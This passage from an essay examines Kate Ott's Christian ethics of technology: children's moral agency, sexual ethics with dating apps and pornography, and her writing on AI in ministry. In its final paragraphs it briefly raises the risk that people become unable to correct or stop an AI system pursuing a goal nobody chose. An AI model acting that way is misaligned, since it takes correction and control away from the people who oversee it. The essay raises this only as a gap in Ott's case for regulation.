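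This argument is persuasive against unplugging altogether, but much less so against Concordia's advice, since people can still contact the 60 friends after dinner. Francis, too, warned against excessive attachment, which is different from telling people to give up computers.

She also objects that screen-time rules are "blunt instruments" if they ignore what the child is doing. An hour on a video call with a grandparent counts the same as an hour of scrolling. Lists of digital dos and don'ts also go out of date quickly. She prefers a values-based approach, in which a family or church learns how the technology works and asks how their own values apply in each situation. They might ask what love of neighbor looks like online, or how to see the image of God in the people whose photos they comment on. In parenting tips for Sojourners in 2016, Ott said she asked her children's permission before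 posting pictures of them. She wanted them to think before they posted and to learn that consent means "an active yes". She similarly teaches parents to let toddlers decide who may hug them.

This takes more time and knowledge than setting a limit does. In 2023 Ott asked readers whether their faith communities had discussed how algorithms work, and admitted that her own hadn't, although she had written a book on the subject. A family whose church hasn't discussed them either needs some other guidance in the meantime.

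In practice the two approaches often overlap. On the Faith Lutheran blog, a parent describes a rule that the children, aged 11 and 14, may not download any app without a parent's consent. Each request starts a discussion of what the app is for, and the older child has become thoughtful about what she downloads. Ott objects to rules that end discussion, so her criticism does not apply to this one. On the podcast Orthodox Christian Parenting, Felicia Wu Song, whose book *Restless Devices* Ott quotes with approval, recommends setting healthy boundaries and being willing to experiment. Ott's own habit of asking before she posts a photo is itself a good rule.

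### Children as moral agents online

Ott takes the same view of rules in *Taking Children's Moral Lives Seriously* (2019), an article in the journal Religions, where she writes that Christians shouldn't "completely jettison" them, only stop using them to cut off creative discernment. The article connects her work on technology to her earlier claim that young people have moral agency. In 2007 she had wavered over whether adolescents were already moral agents or still becoming them. Now, drawing on Traina and Wall, she holds that children of any age are complete moral agents. A three-year-old who defends another child from teasing acts morally, even if she can barely say why.

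Her main example comes from Bridgeport, where in 2003 she co-led an after-school program for about 25 children aged 5 to 12. Broken glass and drug paraphernalia made it hard for them to play outside. The leaders asked the children to design a better community, and they built a model from cardboard boxes, paint and popsicle sticks on a 12-foot piece of plywood. It had a hospital, parks and clean beaches. The children added a daycare center after a toddler kept trying to help with the painting. Ott regards this as ethics, because the children decided what their community should value and had to treat each other according to those values while they built it.

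She sees the same kind of creativity in children who build worlds in the video games Minecraft and Fortnite, but she notes that these games have more built-in values than plywood does, including survival by fighting. Her strongest online examples are political. Bana Alabed, a Syrian girl, used Twitter to tell the world about the siege of Aleppo, though she was below the site's minimum age. Students who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, organized a national march online and pressured companies that supported gun makers and sellers.

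Alabed's mother managed the account with her, which Ott doesn't mention. This makes the girl a weaker example of what children do with technology themselves, though it doesn't refute Ott, who never treats independence as a requirement for agency. Ott grants that most children who log on to a game won't do anything comparable, and that some use their digital skills to do harm. The examples also fit poorly with her view of digital literacy. She writes that people of any age can take part and create online, sometimes without background knowledge, but the book makes understanding the technology the first step toward using it ethically. The students in Florida knew how to reach an audience, and they could do so without knowing how Twitter's algorithm ranked their posts or what the company did with their data.

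Ott also follows Traina in holding that a dependent child is accountable for what she does, but less so than an adult. Online, a thirteen-year-old's cruel comment can stay on record in the same form as an adult's, and strangers who find it years later may not know how young the writer was. Ott's case for forgiveness is stronger for that thirteen-year-old than for a governor or a professional athlete.

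## The move to Garrett-Evangelical and the work on AI

Ott left Drew a year after becoming a full professor there. On July 1, 2022, she became the Stead Professor of Christian Social Ethics at Garrett-Evangelical and director of its Stead Center for Ethics and Values. Brent Waters, the only person to have held the chair before her, had directed the center since 2001 and retired that day. According to Garrett-Evangelical's *Ethics Professor, Rev. Dr. Brent P. Waters, Retires After 21 Years* (2022), he specialized in bioethics and political thought, and under him the center addressed medical technology at the beginning and end of life, human experimentation, war, economics and the environment.

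The seminary gave its reasons for choosing Ott in *Dr. Kate Ott Named Jerre and Mary Joy Stead Professor*. President Javier Viera said that she could write for scholars, churches and the general public, and expected her to widen the center's audience. Brian Bantum, who chaired the search committee, praised the connections she made between technology, children's advocacy and Christian life. Ott had once expected that writing for parents would keep her from full acceptance in the academy. Appointment announcements routinely praise the person appointed, but here the seminary counted her writing for readers outside the academy as a strength.

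Ott said she would continue the center's work on technology and bioethics while adding a broader range of topics and more diverse voices. The items that Garrett-Evangelical has since filed under the center's name mostly fit the second half of that plan. They include an authors' panel on purity culture and politics, an antiracism workshop, work on ecological justice with the Evanston NAACP, and the first lecture in a series named for two of the seminary's alumni, James Cone and emilie townes, who taught Ott during her doctorate. In *Truth in Shades of Black*, Perry announced the lecture for February 15, 2024. None of these events was about technology, and the filing doesn't show how much the center did for each one.

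Ott still held both posts in August 2026, according to Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary's directory. The seminary's page on the center, *Stead Center for Ethics and Values*, also lists her as director.

Her research at Garrett includes the Abortion & Religion Project, in which scholars are collecting hundreds of abortion stories through long interviews with women of several religions. Ott interviews Catholics, and she told Perry in *Religion and Abortion* that most of them experience what scholars call "moral stress". Some repeat the teaching they grew up with and hope that God will eventually forgive them. Others say that God is with them, whatever the church teaches. Her colleagues find the same stress among Protestant women whose denominations support access to abortion. Ott concludes that when a church supports these women but stays silent, they hear only the louder voices against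 them. She made much the same argument about silent seminaries in 2009, but she now has first-hand accounts to draw on.

Ott asks each woman what she would tell someone else in her tradition who was seeking an abortion. If the answer is kinder than the woman's judgment of herself, Ott repeats it and tells her it applies to her too. A Catholic who accepts the church's teaching might reply that some of this stress is simply conscience, and the interviews can't settle that disagreement. They are better evidence for Ott's other point, that the women reason carefully about what they owe to other people, including the children many of them already have.

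### *Sex, Tech, and Faith*

Ott began *Sex, Tech, and Faith*, her next book after *Christian Ethics for a Digital Society*, while she was at Drew. It came out in August 2022, a month after she started at Garrett. The book combines her work on sexuality education with her work on technology, covering online pornography, dating apps, sexting, sexual encounters in virtual reality, and sex robots. Ott argues that rule-based sexual ethics can't keep up with such inventions and mostly produces shame.

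She replaces the rules with an ideal called erotic attunement, which she takes from Cristina Traina, whose account of children's moral agency she had already adopted. White (2023), in *A tech-savvy Christian sexual ethic*, explains it as paying attention to one's own and other people's feelings, needs and desires, and adjusting to them. Ott regards sexual pleasure as a good that God created. She doesn't rule out particular acts altogether, but she says two people must consider what an act does to each of them in their situation, not only whether they want to do it.

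Ott's discussion of dating apps in *Sex, Tech, and Faith* follows the process from her 2018 book. She first explains how various apps and their algorithms work. Rick Pidcock, who reviewed the book for Reading Religion, reports her view that most current apps encourage false promises and can trap users in stereotypes. For the theology, she turns to the Song of Songs, biblical love poetry in which a woman and a man both speak of their desire, and draws from it a model of mutual attention that links sexuality with spirituality. Readers then decide whether their own use of an app leaves room for that kind of attention.

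Attunement gives better guidance once two people have started talking. Someone browsing photographs can't adjust to the feelings of a person who doesn't yet know about them, and the company's algorithm has already decided whose photographs appear. Ott's explanation of the algorithm helps users see this but doesn't give them a way to change it.

Ott differs more clearly from other Christians on pornography. She distinguishes material that shows mutual pleasure from material that is violent, sexist or racist. She wants viewers to ask whether the producer treats performers ethically, whether they are watching compulsively, and whether they are honoring another person's body or using it as an object. According to White, Ott doesn't expect these questions to lead everyone to one correct answer, because pornography's effects also depend on the viewer's age, state of mind and reasons for watching.

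Christians with a traditional sexual ethic would object regardless of the answers to the questions about producers. They believe that God made sex for the marriage of a man and a woman, and that Jesus condemned looking at another person with lust as adultery of the heart. In their view, the viewer is still lusting even if the performers consent and are paid fairly. Ott distinguishes lust from enjoying sexual pleasure without exploiting anyone, but these Christians believe that such pleasure also belongs within marriage.

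They could also dispute her claim that rules can't keep up. A list of approved apps goes out of date, but a rule against sex outside marriage applied to virtual-reality hookups from the start. New technology doesn't make that rule wrong or harmful, though Ott may be right that it is. Her alternative also depends on a person's starting values. White names respect for oneself and others, shared joy, and nonviolence as the values that stand out in the book. A reader who put chastity or lifelong fidelity first could use the same method and reject most of the technologies Ott discusses.

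Pidcock praises Ott for never telling readers what to conclude, but he also writes that Christians who want to embrace virtual reality for sexual exploration must first take apart the belief that such exploration is wrong. Ott asks traditional readers to give up more than this belief. She criticizes penal substitution, the doctrine that Jesus took the punishment human beings deserved. She holds that this doctrine, together with the glorification of women's suffering and self-sacrifice, has led to centuries of violence against women. Many Protestants consider the doctrine central to their faith and would answer that abusers misuse it.

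Ott has a strong reply about what rules leave out. White reports that one in four young adults in the United States experienced online sexual harassment or abuse by the age of 18. A teenager taught only what not to do has learned little about recognizing harassment or getting help. Still, a traditional church could teach teenagers to do both without giving up its view of marriage.

The two reviewers largely share Ott's outlook, so their praise mainly shows how the book works for readers who already accept its premises. White calls its treatment of each technology precise and nuanced, and recommends it especially to youth leaders, parents, teachers and young adults. Like Pidcock, she singles out the youth study guide, which has scripture texts, questions and group exercises. Pidcock finds the book too short and wants Ott to discuss how the patriarchal sexual ethic within the Bible changed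 over time. He also predicts that Christians "of a more traditional mindset" will not receive it well.

### "Artificial intelligence is here"

The book's discussion of robots had already led Ott to questions about AI. She sees people as co-creators with God, and asks what consciousness and love could mean between a maker and its creation when the maker has the power. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, churches began asking more practical questions.

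By March 2023, Ott had discussed the ethics of using ChatGPT in ministry on the first episode of a revived Methodist podcast, according to the Greater New Jersey Conference's *Uncovered Dish podcast serves up healthy wisdom* (2023) and United Methodist Insight's *Uncovered Dish Christian Leadership Podcast Returns*. Her fullest statement on AI is *Artificial intelligence is here. Now what?*, which she published in the Presbyterian Outlook, a church magazine, in February 2024. That June, she appeared on Washington National Cathedral's podcast Crossroads, in the episode *Christian Ethics for Today's Digital Revolution* (2024).

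Ott wrote the article to counter two reactions to AI, awe and fear, and focused mostly on fear. In a survey by the Barna Group, a Christian research firm, more than half of Christians thought AI was not good for the church, and slightly more would be disappointed if their church used it. Ott replies that no technology is simply good or bad, "not even atomic energy". She adds that churches already use AI if they have a website or Facebook group, take donations online, or rely on Bible apps, email or shared calendars.

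That list is too broad. A spam filter uses machine learning, but a church can run a plain website or a shared calendar without any AI. The people in the survey may also have been thinking of something other than their email, and a person can consistently let software catch spam but not want it to write the sermon.

Ott asks why people who are comfortable with a voice assistant might recoil from a sermon by ChatGPT, or from Renée, a digital assistant that helps newcomers at one congregation. She traces the discomfort to the Christian belief that human beings are special, which seems threatened if a machine can express itself and respond like a person. But a churchgoer could object to the sermon for simpler reasons. They may want to hear from someone who knows the congregation and believes what they are saying, and they may feel deceived if the pastor presents a machine's words as his own.

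She is more open to chatbots for spiritual support, provided they supplement human care. Her main example is Seekr, which the theologian Philip Butler built for Black users because many chatbots default to language patterns that designers associate with white women. Ott says Butler's research shows that such chatbots are effective for limited purposes, and suggests they can help older people, neurodivergent people and those with social anxiety. Because Butler is also a developer, evidence from other researchers would be useful. Although developers may intend their chatbots as a supplement, a lonely user can come to rely on one instead of calling anyone.

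For the podcast, Ott had typed the hosts' questions into ChatGPT and compared its answers with her own. She found the answers uncannily similar on how AI works and what it might contribute to education and ministry. ChatGPT did worse on questions that called for a creative ethical response, often just attaching a Bible quotation to a basic answer. Its answers also included a caution that it was no substitute for a minister's pastoral care. The article is from 2024, but Ott made the comparison about a year earlier, using an early version of ChatGPT, and she was the only judge, so this anecdote doesn't show how current models would do.

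Ott also calls ChatGPT "artificial general intelligence", in contrast to the "narrow" intelligence of a voice assistant. Most people who work on AI use "general intelligence" only for a system that can match human beings across nearly all intellectual tasks, which ChatGPT could not do in early 2024. Ott seems to mean that it could handle many kinds of question. The mistake matters because the article asks Christians to learn the differences between kinds of AI, and a reader could conclude from it that general intelligence had arrived in 2022.

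### Bias, rules and regulation

Ott is more convincing when she discusses where AI goes wrong. Designers bring conscious and unconscious biases, data sets have flaws, and users affect the models they help to train. She calls these "human points of intervention" and often points of human moral failure. People therefore share responsibility at every stage, and can also do something about it. She also mentions the energy AI consumes, the mining of minerals for electronics, and the waste from discarded hardware, which users don't see. She gives no figures for these, so readers can't tell how much a church's own use adds.

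She asks for regulation of the design and production of "certain forms of AI", and for more diverse groups of designers and users, to reduce racial, gender and ableist bias. Seekr is a good example of what a different designer may notice. A diverse team can still train a model on bad data, though, so a regulator would also have to test the finished system. Ott doesn't say which forms of AI she means or who should regulate them.

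Ott rejects the seemingly safe rule that churches should use AI only to make everyday administrative work easier, because a message that looks administrative may come from someone in trouble. An automatic reply is fine for confirming a request, but another email may need a phone call so that the person can hear the pastor's voice. She wants ministers to ask each time what loving their neighbor requires. Her objection defeats that rule, but a church could adopt a better one, such as having a person read every message before a reply goes out. A busy church office would probably find that easier to follow than asking Ott's question about each email.

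Ott wants whole congregations, not only ministers, to take part in this discernment, perhaps with help from a local computer scientist or a session their denomination designs. She also wants them to press for regulation as well as change their own habits.

In her 2025 talk to pastors, Ott described three ways of responding to digital technology. Some people treat it as a mere instrument, and others think it has infinite power. She favors the view that people and technology are "co-constitutive", meaning that they shape each other. In the article she had also written that AI "is not simply a tool". This is why she wants churches to consider how regular use affects a minister, as well as whether a particular prayer or newsletter turns out well.

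The uses she listed for congregations included chatbots for pastoral care and evangelism, written and visual material for worship, help with accessibility, and research for sermons. She gave the pastors four ethical considerations:

- AI can reduce human contact in some activities while freeing time for other responsibilities.
- It has an environmental impact.
- AI systems have biases.
- Their use raises concerns about privacy and data.

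The first is a trade-off whose value depends on how the pastor uses the time. An hour that AI saves on the newsletter could go to a hospital visit or to more email. Privacy gets much less attention in the 2024 article, although it may be the most pressing of the four for clergy. A pastor who pastes a parishioner's message into a chatbot for help with a reply may be sharing confidential information with a company. Ott also referred the pastors to another of her pieces, "Is It Ethical for a Pastor to Use ChatGPT?", on the Stead Center's website. It appeared in InStead, which the center had started before she arrived as a section for discussing ethical questions, according to *The Stead Center for Ethics and Values Launches New Website* (2020).

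The article and the slides from the talk cover AI in ministry, human uniqueness, bias, the environment, privacy and, in passing, jobs. Neither discusses the risk that people might become unable to correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Ott comes closest in the article, where she repeats a list of aims from AI and Faith, a group of technologists, theologians and scholars. The list includes safe AI and limits on autonomous weapons, but she doesn't develop either point.

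Ott can reasonably leave out the risk of losing control of AI in a magazine article for Presbyterians and a talk about congregations, but the omission matters more in her case for regulation. She looks for failure in designers' choices, the data, and users' behavior, while people who worry about control fear that a system could pursue a goal that none of its makers or users chose. A regulator choosing the "certain forms of AI" to restrict would have to consider that danger as well as bias.
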